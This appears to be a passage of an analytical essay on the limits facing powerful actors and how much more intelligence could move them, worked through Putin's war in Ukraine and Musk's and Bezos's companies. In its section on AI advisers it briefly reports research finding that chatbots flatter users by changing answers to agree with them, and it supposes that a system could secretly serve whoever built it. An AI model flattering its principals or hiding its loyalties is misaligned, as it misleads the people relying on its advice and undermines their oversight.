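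Supply lines and terrain are more physical limits on Russia. Tanks need fuel and shells weigh the same however good the planning is. In 2025 Russian lorries could get within about 20 miles of the front without much danger, but in 2026 drones cut the routes so badly that some troops ran short of ammunition. With better planning, Russia could spread out its depots, find safer roads or attack over easier ground. Russia advanced about 15 metres a day at Chasiv Yar, where the defenders held high ground behind a canal, and nearly 300 metres a day near Huliaipole. Part of that difference would disappear if Russia moved its army to the easier place, because Ukraine would move troops there too.

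Manpower may become the main limit if losses continue. Russia lost between 30,000 and 34,000 soldiers a month in the first half of 2026 and recruited about 27,000. No plan can quickly increase the number of Russians old enough to fight, but Russia has many men it has not called up. The present limit is therefore political, because Putin has to pay volunteers enormous bonuses or risk unrest by forcing reservists to serve. Machines that replaced soldiers would ease this limit more than clever advice would.

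Western help for Ukraine depends on decisions by other governments. This limit on Putin can change quickly. The United States suspended military aid and intelligence-sharing for about a week in March 2025, though because of American politics rather than Russian planning. Private companies also affect the war. SpaceX restricted Russian use of its Starlink satellite network in early 2026, which CSIS thinks made it harder for Russian commanders to control their troops. In November, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Ані російські, ані українські сили не просунулися на фронті 28 листопада* (2026), failures in Starshield, a related network for governments, hampered Ukraine's drone strikes. A shrewder ruler might have kept Ukraine's allies divided, or built his own satellite network before he needed it.

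Sanctions have slowed Russia but not stopped it. Its economy grew by only 0.6 per cent in 2025, and about half the government's budget goes on the armed forces, the arms industry, internal security and debt. Russian officials got round many of the restrictions by selling more to China and moving oil in a "shadow fleet" of tankers with obscure owners, so better thinking has already weakened this limit somewhat. Secrecy about the invasion probably made the initial damage worse. Western governments froze about $300 billion of the central bank's reserves, and officials could have moved some of that money beforehand if they had known the date of the invasion.

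Russia's nuclear weapons protect Putin from a direct NATO attack, but NATO's weapons also deter him from bombing Ukraine's supply depots in Poland. More intelligence would not change how much destruction a warhead causes, but it could in principle change the balance by helping one side find the other's submarines or intercept its missiles. It could also help a ruler judge when a threat would fail, and his opponents could make the same calculation.

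### Why bad news does not reach a dictator

People in a state may know everything its ruler needs to know without ever telling him. The economist Ronald Wintrobe calls this the dictator's dilemma in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998). People who fear a ruler pretend to support him and his plans, so he cannot tell real support from pretence. The more they fear him, the less he can learn from what they tell him.

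Small exaggerations quickly add up to a large error. Suppose the true chance of a quick victory is 20 per cent, or odds of 1 to 4, and the report passes through five levels of officials. If each official doubles the odds to please his superior, the ruler hears odds of 8 to 1, or a chance of 89 per cent. He could correct the figure if he knew how much each official exaggerated, but the officials have every reason to hide this.

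The dilemma was visible at a televised meeting of Putin's Security Council three days before the invasion. Putin questioned Sergei Naryshkin, the head of foreign intelligence, about recognising two breakaway regions of Ukraine. Naryshkin stammered, and Putin kept telling him to speak plainly until he gave the required answer. After that, few officials would volunteer a warning that an invasion might fail.

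### Why a dictator may prefer mediocre aides

A ruler could try to solve the problem by appointing more capable people, but they may be more dangerous to him. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin analyse this choice in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011). In their model, a dictator appoints a chief adviser, or vizier, whom plotters may try to win over. A competent vizier can judge how strong a plot is, which makes him useful but also lets him see when he would gain from betraying the dictator.

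As a simplified example, suppose a vizier values keeping his job at 1, joining a successful plot at 3 and joining a failed one at −5, because the ruler would execute him. One plot in four is strong and has an 80 per cent chance of success if he joins. The others have a 10 per cent chance if he joins, and no plot succeeds without him.

- **An able vizier** recognises a strong plot. Joining it is worth 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 5 = 1.4, which is more than his job, so he betrays the ruler. Joining a weak plot is worth −4.2, so he stays loyal.
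- **A mediocre vizier** cannot tell the plots apart. Joining one is worth 0.25 × 1.4 − 0.75 × 4.2 = −2.8 on average, so he always stays loyal.

If there is one plot a year, the able vizier's betrayal gives the ruler a 20 per cent chance of losing power. Suppose the yearly chance of losing power to other dangers, such as a lost war, is 5 per cent with an able vizier and 10 per cent with a mediocre one. The total risk is 24 per cent with the able vizier and 10 per cent with the mediocre one, so a rational ruler picks the mediocre one. But if only one plot in fifty is strong, the total risk with the able vizier falls to about 6.5 per cent, and he becomes the better choice. This fits Egorov and Sonin's conclusion that weak and vulnerable dictators sacrifice the most competence.

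Russia offers examples on both sides. Yevgeny Prigozhin, whose mercenaries captured the city of Bakhmut in May 2023, marched on Moscow a month later and died in a plane crash that August. Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the general staff, kept his job for years after the failure at Kyiv. But Putin also kept Elvira Nabiullina, a very capable economist, at the head of the central bank. She commands no troops, so her ability threatens him much less. The trade-off is probably sharpest in the army and the secret services, where bad advice led to the failure of 2022.

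### Whether an AI adviser would help

An AI system has no career or family that a ruler could threaten. It could read the agents' original reports instead of a summary that five frightened officials had made more optimistic. In the example above, only the agents' own exaggeration would remain, and the ruler would hear that the chance of victory was 33 per cent instead of 89. The system could also compare the reports with opinion polls and satellite photographs. Many copies could check many reports at once, though they might all miss the same errors.

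However, the engineers who build the system are also the dictator's subordinates, and they may train it on official propaganda or penalize it for unwelcome answers. AI systems can learn to flatter even without such pressure. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that chatbots often changed their answers to agree with the user, partly because the people who rate answers during training tend to prefer agreement. A ruler who rewards only good news could end up with an AI that gives him only good news.

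Putin would again have to choose between loyalty and competence. According to CSIS, Russia ranks 28th of 36 countries in AI, and its best model trails even older American ones. He could rely on a weaker Russian system, or ask a stronger foreign one about his war plans and risk revealing them to an enemy. Even a Russian system could secretly serve whoever built it rather than him.

An AI adviser would therefore help a dictator who wanted the truth more than one who wanted reassurance. He could have it make thousands of short-term predictions, compare them with what happened, and trust it only where it had done well. But he could have kept score of his human advisers' predictions in the same way. The limits in Putin's case, including his own sources of information, compare as follows:

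| Limit | Is it physical? | What intelligence could change |
|---|---|---|
| Supply lines and terrain | Partly: fuel and shells have weight, and armies must cross the ground | Safer routes, better timing and easier places to attack |
| Drones and defences | No | New tactics and weapons, until the enemy adapts |
| Number of soldiers | Partly: people take years to grow up | Fewer wasted lives, and perhaps machines in place of men |
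| Ukrainian resistance | No | A correct forecast before invading, but probably not much willingness to submit |
| Western aid | No | Diplomacy that divides Ukraine's allies, if they can be divided |
| Sanctions | No | New customers and trade routes, at a cost |
| Nuclear deterrence | Partly: the damage is physical, the threat is not | Better judgement of threats, and possibly new defences |
| False reports to the ruler | No | A great deal, if he lets people or machines contradict him |

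## Worked example: Musk, Bezos and their companies

Musk and Bezos face different limits from Putin because they can't conscript soldiers or jail critics. They have to hire people, sell things and obey the law.

### What their fortunes measure

TASS's *Musk’s wealth is $43 bln above combined fortune of world's next three* (2026) reports that Bloomberg's index put Musk's fortune at $902 billion and Bezos's at $372 billion on 3 December 2026. Most of this is in shares, whose price is a bad guide to power. Gestión's *Pasión por el espacio convierte a Jeff Bezos en el segundo más* reports that Bezos became $87 billion richer in October when outside investors valued Blue Origin at $140 billion, but the valuation did not improve the company's rockets.

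Control matters more. Musk owns about 35 per cent of SpaceX, but many of his shares carry ten votes each. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) warns investors that he can decide any shareholder vote.

Musk's power has grown slightly more slowly than his wealth if it is measured by rocket launches, and not at all if it is measured by people sent to Mars, since he has sent none. SpaceX launched 8 rockets in 2016 and 165 in 2025, about 21 times as many, while his fortune grew about 42-fold, from $11 billion to $462 billion. For launches, that gives an elasticity of power with respect to wealth of about 0.8, though the launches are part of what made him rich.

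### The rocket equation

A rocket moves by throwing exhaust backwards, and at lift-off it has to carry all the propellant it will burn later. The formula, which Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published in 1903, is

Δv = vₑ × ln(m₀ / m₁)

Here Δv is the change in speed, vₑ is the speed of the exhaust, m₀ is the mass at lift-off, m₁ is the mass once the propellant has gone, and ln is the natural logarithm. Reaching a low orbit takes about 9.4 km/s, including losses to gravity and air resistance. With exhaust at 3.5 km/s,

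m₀ / m₁ = e^(9.4/3.5) ≈ 14.7

A single-stage rocket must therefore start about 15 times heavier than it ends, however intelligent its designers are. Of 1,000 tonnes on the launch pad, 932 are propellant, which leaves 68 for tanks, engines and cargo.

But engineers can choose a different design. Suppose tanks and engines make up 6 per cent of the weight of a fuelled stage. A single-stage rocket of 1,000 tonnes then carries about 9 tonnes of cargo. A two-stage rocket of the same weight, which drops its empty lower stage on the way up, carries about 46. If tanks and engines make up 7 per cent instead, the single-stage rocket can't reach orbit even without cargo, while the two-stage rocket still carries 42 tonnes.

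The laws of physics would also allow much lower launch prices. A kilogram in low orbit has gained about 9 kilowatt-hours of energy, roughly a dollar's worth of electricity. Launch companies have charged thousands of times that, largely because they threw away an expensive rocket after every flight.

### What engineering did to the price

*The Recent Large Reduction in Space Launch Cost*, a 2018 NASA paper, compares SpaceX's Falcon 9 with earlier rockets and finds that the launch cost per kilogram fell by about 85 per cent. According to New Space Economy, the Falcon 9 figure is the list price of $62 million divided by a maximum load of 22,800 kilograms. The table adds two more figures calculated from list prices in the same way.

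| Rocket | Price per kilogram |
|---|---|
| Average, 1970 to 2000 | $18,500 |
| Falcon 9 in 2013, before any booster had landed | $4,300 |
| Falcon 9 in 2018, at maximum load | $2,720 |
| Falcon 9 in 2024, with the booster recovered | about $4,000 |

The well-known price of $2,720 per kilogram overstates the savings from reuse because it assumes a load of 22,800 kilograms, which a Falcon 9 can carry only if SpaceX discards the booster. It can carry about 17,500 kilograms when the booster returns. Most of the fall in price came before reuse, when SpaceX was making most parts itself and keeping the design simple. Between 2013 and 2024 the price fell by only about 30 per cent after inflation.

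SpaceX gained more from reusing boosters than its customers did. In 2020 one of its executives put the full cost of a flight with a used booster at $28 million, less than half the list price. No rival could undercut SpaceX, so it kept the difference. It also used the cheap flights to build Starlink. Fortune (2026) reports SpaceX's claim that it has launched more than 80 per cent of the mass sent to orbit each year since 2023, though much of that mass is its own satellites. An actor can therefore gain enormous power without approaching the limits set by physics.

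### Why Blue Origin fell behind

Bezos founded Blue Origin in 2000, about two years before Musk founded SpaceX. SpaceX reached orbit in 2008 and Blue Origin in January 2025. Gestión puts SpaceX's revenue last year at $18.7 billion and Blue Origin's at about $0.8 billion, though SpaceX's accounts now include Musk's AI company, xAI, and his social network, X.

A shortage of money doesn't explain the gap. Bezos says he has put $28 billion of his own money into Blue Origin, according to *Pendanaan USD 10 Miliar Blue Origin Dongkrak Kekayaan Jeff Bezos*, while SpaceX had raised perhaps $12 billion from investors before it merged with xAI in 2026. A difference in intelligence probably doesn't explain it either, since both companies hired from the same pool of engineers.

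Timing explains some of it. Bezos spent fairly little on Blue Origin in its early years, reaching about $1 billion a year only around 2017, and he was also running Amazon until 2021. The effort an owner puts into a contest matters more than the size of the fortune he could draw on. Mollman (2023) reports that by 2023 Bezos wanted Blue Origin to move faster.

SpaceX also had to sell launches to survive, so it got a lot of practice. Suppose each doubling of a company's total launches cuts its cost per launch by 15 per cent. SpaceX has made about 650 orbital launches, roughly seven doublings more than a company that has made five, so its cost per launch would be 0.85⁷, or about a third, of the other company's. Bezos could not simply buy those seven doublings, because engineers learn from each launch what to change before the next.

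Luck mattered too. SpaceX's first three rockets failed, and Musk had almost run out of money when the fourth reached orbit in September 2008. NASA gave the company a $1.6 billion contract that December. If the fourth rocket had also failed, people might now cite Blue Origin as evidence that patience works.

Two companies are too few to separate these causes. Practice is probably the most important, and a cleverer owner couldn't have replaced it entirely by thinking. Blue Origin still hasn't had enough of it. In May 2026 an explosion during an engine test set back its large rocket, New Glenn. In July, *Bezos's Blue Origin takes outside money at $130bn* (Dina, 2026) reported that Bezos was seeking outside investors after 25 years of paying for everything himself.

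### Musk's forecasts for Mars

Musk wants a permanent city on Mars. According to Fortune (2026), SpaceX's board has granted him a billion shares that he will receive only if a million people live there and the company's market value reaches $7.5 trillion. At 100 passengers a ship, moving a million people would take 10,000 flights, not counting cargo.

Ships can reach Mars cheaply only when Earth and Mars line up, which happens every 26 months. Space Daily's *Five uncrewed Starship rockets are projected to launch toward Mars* (2026) explains that each window lasts about a month and that the next opens in November 2026. A company that misses a window by a few weeks therefore launches more than two years late.

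| Year | Musk's or SpaceX's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | People on Mars in 10 years at best, 15 to 20 at worst | The best case failed, and the worst case runs to 2031 |
| 2016 | An uncrewed Dragon capsule to Mars as soon as 2018 | SpaceX dropped the plan in 2017 |
| 2017 | Cargo ships in 2022 and people in 2024 | The full Starship rocket first flew in 2023 |
| 2024 | About five uncrewed Starships in 2026 | Starship first reached orbit in September 2026 |
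| 2025 | An even chance of an uncrewed flight by the end of 2026, and people from 2029 | SpaceX put the Moon first in February 2026 |

Between 2017 and 2025, Musk's date for landing people on Mars slipped from 2024 to 2029. The landing was seven years away in 2017 and four years away in 2025, so it got three years closer in eight years. At that rate, the remaining four years would take about eleven, and people would land in about 2036. This projection is crude but probably a better guide than his own dates.

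Starship's first orbital flight, on 28 September 2026, was a partial success. One of its three main engines shut down early, as WAM's *SpaceX’s latest Starship engine failure could affect Nasa’s Moon mission programme* (2026) reports, but the ship still released its satellites. A loaded Starship needs refuelling in orbit before it can go to Mars. In mid-October, the space journalist Andrew Jones wrote in *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old* (2026) that SpaceX had not yet shown it could do this, which in practice ruled out the November window.

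The windows also slow learning. SpaceX flew Starship in May, July and September 2026, about once every nine weeks. Ten flights at that pace take just over a year and a half. Ten rounds of Mars landings, each using the lessons of the one before, would take almost 20 years. SpaceX could send several designs in the same window, but it couldn't use the results from one ship to improve another already on its way. Hi-News.ru's *Илон Маск отказался от Марса* (2026) reports that Musk now prefers the Moon partly because it is much closer, which also means he can correct mistakes sooner.

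Greater intelligence would be especially valuable here because tests are so scarce. An engineer who could find half the faults by simulation might need several fewer launch windows for testing. The planets wouldn't line up any more often, although a much more powerful engine would make each window wider.

### What Musk's money bought in politics

Musk spent about $290 million, or about a tenth of one per cent of his fortune, helping Donald Trump and other Republicans in the 2024 election. Trump won and put him in charge of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a drive to cut government. As with other campaign spending, the result alone can't show how many votes the money moved. It was less than 2 per cent of what all sides spent on federal races that year, and Trump might well have won without it. The money may have bought Musk more influence over Trump than over voters.

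Musk did worse in Wisconsin, where he and groups he funded spent more than $20 million on a state supreme court race in April 2025. He also handed two voters cheques for $1 million each. His candidate, Brad Schimel, lost by 10 points, close to the conservative candidate's 11-point loss in a similar race in 2023. Schimel's opponent, Susan Crawford, told voters she was running against the richest man in the world, so Musk's spending also helped her campaign. As with Putin in Ukraine, a visible effort provoked a larger one against it.

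DOGE's failure was easier to foresee. In October 2024 Musk said it could cut at least $2 trillion from the federal budget, though by January he was calling $2 trillion a best case. The government spent about $6.8 trillion in 2024, but Congress sets only about $1.8 trillion of that each year, including defence. Most of the rest went on pensions, health care and interest, which DOGE could not cut without new laws. Firing every civilian federal employee would have saved only about $300 billion a year.

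By October 2025, DOGE claimed to have saved $214 billion, about a tenth of its original target. That figure was probably far too high. When Politico checked $32.7 billion of claimed savings on contracts, it found about $1.4 billion in savings. Total federal spending rose by about 4 per cent that year.

Anyone who looked up the budget could have seen the problem, so more intelligence would probably have led Musk to promise less rather than save more. He had very little power to make the budget balance, but he had considerable power to stop things. The federal civilian workforce fell by about 9 per cent in 2025, and DOGE helped to close USAID, the American foreign aid agency.

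Musk's later political efforts achieved less. He left the government in May 2025 and campaigned against Trump's main budget bill, which became law on 4 July. The next day he announced a new political party, the America Party, but within weeks he was reportedly losing interest, and by January 2026 he was funding Republicans again. Tesla's deliveries fell by about 9 per cent in 2025. His politics probably contributed, though so did Chinese competition and the end of an American tax credit.

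Musk's quarrel with Trump in June 2025 is a better guide to his power than any election. Trump threatened to cancel the government contracts of Musk's companies, and Musk threatened to retire the capsule that carries NASA's astronauts, but neither did so. The government depended on SpaceX's rockets, which it could not quickly replace, and SpaceX needed the government as a customer. The rockets gave Musk more political protection than his money, which other donors could match.

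### Limits on the size of a company

Musk and Bezos can't supervise everyone who works for them. In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967), the economist Oliver Williamson argued that some of a boss's intentions are lost at each layer of management. If each of five layers passes on 90 per cent, 59 per cent (0.9⁵) reaches the bottom. If information is lost at the same rate on the way up, the boss works from 59 per cent of the facts.

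On its own, this doesn't severely limit a company's size. Suppose every manager supervises seven people. An extra layer multiplies the staff by 7 and the useful work by 7 × 0.9, or 6.3. The elasticity is ln 6.3 / ln 7, about 0.95, so a company that doubles its staff still gets 93 per cent more useful work. In Williamson's model, a firm stops growing because managers' pay also rises with each layer, until another layer costs more than it adds.

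Companies can also move this limit. In September 2024 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told his managers to raise the ratio of ordinary staff to managers by at least 15 per cent, so that orders would pass through fewer layers. AI managers of the kind Patel imagines might move the limit much further. If each layer passed on 99 per cent, 95 per cent would arrive after five layers. The 90 per cent figure is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the true figure for Amazon or SpaceX.

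Competition law limits companies from outside, mostly by restricting how they grow rather than how big they get. American law lets SpaceX launch most of the world's satellites if it won the business by charging less, but it can stop a company from buying its rivals or shutting them out. Amazon gave up its purchase of iRobot, which makes robot vacuum cleaners, in January 2024 after European regulators objected. The American government is suing Amazon for illegally maintaining a monopoly, with a trial due in 2027. Clever lawyers can delay such cases for years, but a court can still break up a company, as the Supreme Court did with Standard Oil in 1911.

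### Whether corporations are already superhuman

Katja Grace's comparison between companies and AI partly assumes that corporations already have superhuman intelligence. If they do, these limits are direct evidence that such intelligence can be controlled.

Yudkowsky replies in *Corporations vs. superintelligences* that a company is superhuman only at work it can divide among many people. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But a company trying to win at the board game Go in 2010 could hardly have done better than hiring the best player it could find, and it would still have lost to the world champion. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a chess game against more than 50,000 people, who had expert advice and voted on their moves. Yudkowsky adds that outsiders can often see a better strategy than the one a company is following, which should not be possible with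 a true superintelligence.

He is right that companies are poor evidence about an AI system that can have ideas no human could have. They are better evidence about large numbers of AI systems at roughly human level, which would also have to divide up their work. Even then, the comparison is imperfect. Regulators can keep up with a company because its managers think no faster than regulators do and can go to prison, and these limits may not apply to AI systems.

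### Project Prometheus

Bezos and the scientist Vik Bajaj now run Prometheus, formerly Project Prometheus, which aims to build an "artificial general engineer" but doesn't make robots. Axios' *Prometheus, Jeff Bezos' AI startup, is now worth $41 billion* (2026) reports that the company's tools should help engineers design, build and test things ten times as fast. Bezos told Hoffman (2026), in *Jeff Bezos raises $12B for AI that builds things*, that he would like ten engineers to do in one year what now takes 100 engineers ten years.

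In November 2026 he gave the first figures, saying that Prometheus's system designs an analogue chip, a radio or a valve in 12 hours, work that takes teams of 10 to 20 engineers six to nine months. According to *估值410亿美元，贝佐斯打造“物理世界的OpenAI”* (宇航猿, 2026), Prometheus has about 250 employees and has raised about $14.5 billion, and Blue Origin is testing the tools on two projects. Financial Express' *Jeff Bezos returns from retirement to build an Artificial General Engineer* puts the total raised at more than $18 billion.

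Nobody outside the company has confirmed the 12-hour figure. If it is true, designing these parts has become between 365 and 550 times faster, but building and testing the finished product would still take time. Bajaj says a new jet engine often takes about ten years, as businessnovinite.bg's *Безос иска да съкрати години инженерна работа с AI стартъп* reports. To make the whole process ten times as fast, Prometheus would have to cut those ten years to one, which would mean removing most of the testing as well.

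Bezos doesn't think general intelligence is enough for this work. He said in November that six of history's greatest physicists in a room together would have no idea how to build a toaster, because knowing the equations doesn't tell you how to make the parts. They would probably learn quite quickly if they had tools and time, but he is right that the work needs data. The internet holds billions of pages of text but very few records of how metal parts failed in factories. Prometheus creates much of its own data and gets some from manufacturers. Bezos and Bajaj have also discussed a $100 billion fund to buy companies that could use its tools, which might supply more, so Bezos can use his fortune to buy some of the information his AI system cannot work out.

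Prometheus's success might not help Blue Origin catch SpaceX, because SpaceX can use Prometheus's tools too if they are sold to everyone. If Prometheus reserved the best ones for Blue Origin, Bezos would gain an advantage over Musk but lose customers. Prometheus and Blue Origin have no corporate ties, according to Axios, but Blue Origin's chief executive, Dave Limp, sits on Prometheus's board.

For Musk and Bezos, the main limits compare as follows:

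| Limit | Is it physical? | What intelligence could change |
|---|---|---|
| Rocket equation | Yes | Lighter tanks, better engines and more stages, but not the formula |
| Price of reaching orbit | Hardly: the energy costs about $1 per kilogram | A great deal, through reuse and cheaper manufacturing |
| Mars launch windows | Partly: the orbits are fixed, but stronger engines widen the windows | Fewer failed tests and more useful ships in each window |
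| Practice and testing | Partly: some tests must wait for earlier ones | Simulations that replace some of the tests |
| Voters | No | Better choices of candidate and message, until opponents respond |
| Congress and the president | No | Realistic targets and stronger alliances, but not the legal authority to spend or cut |
| Layers of management | No | Much more accurate orders and reports, if AI managers are reliable |
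| Competition law | No | Growth that avoids illegal methods, and longer delays in court |
| Engineering data | No | Better use of each experiment, though somebody still has to run it |
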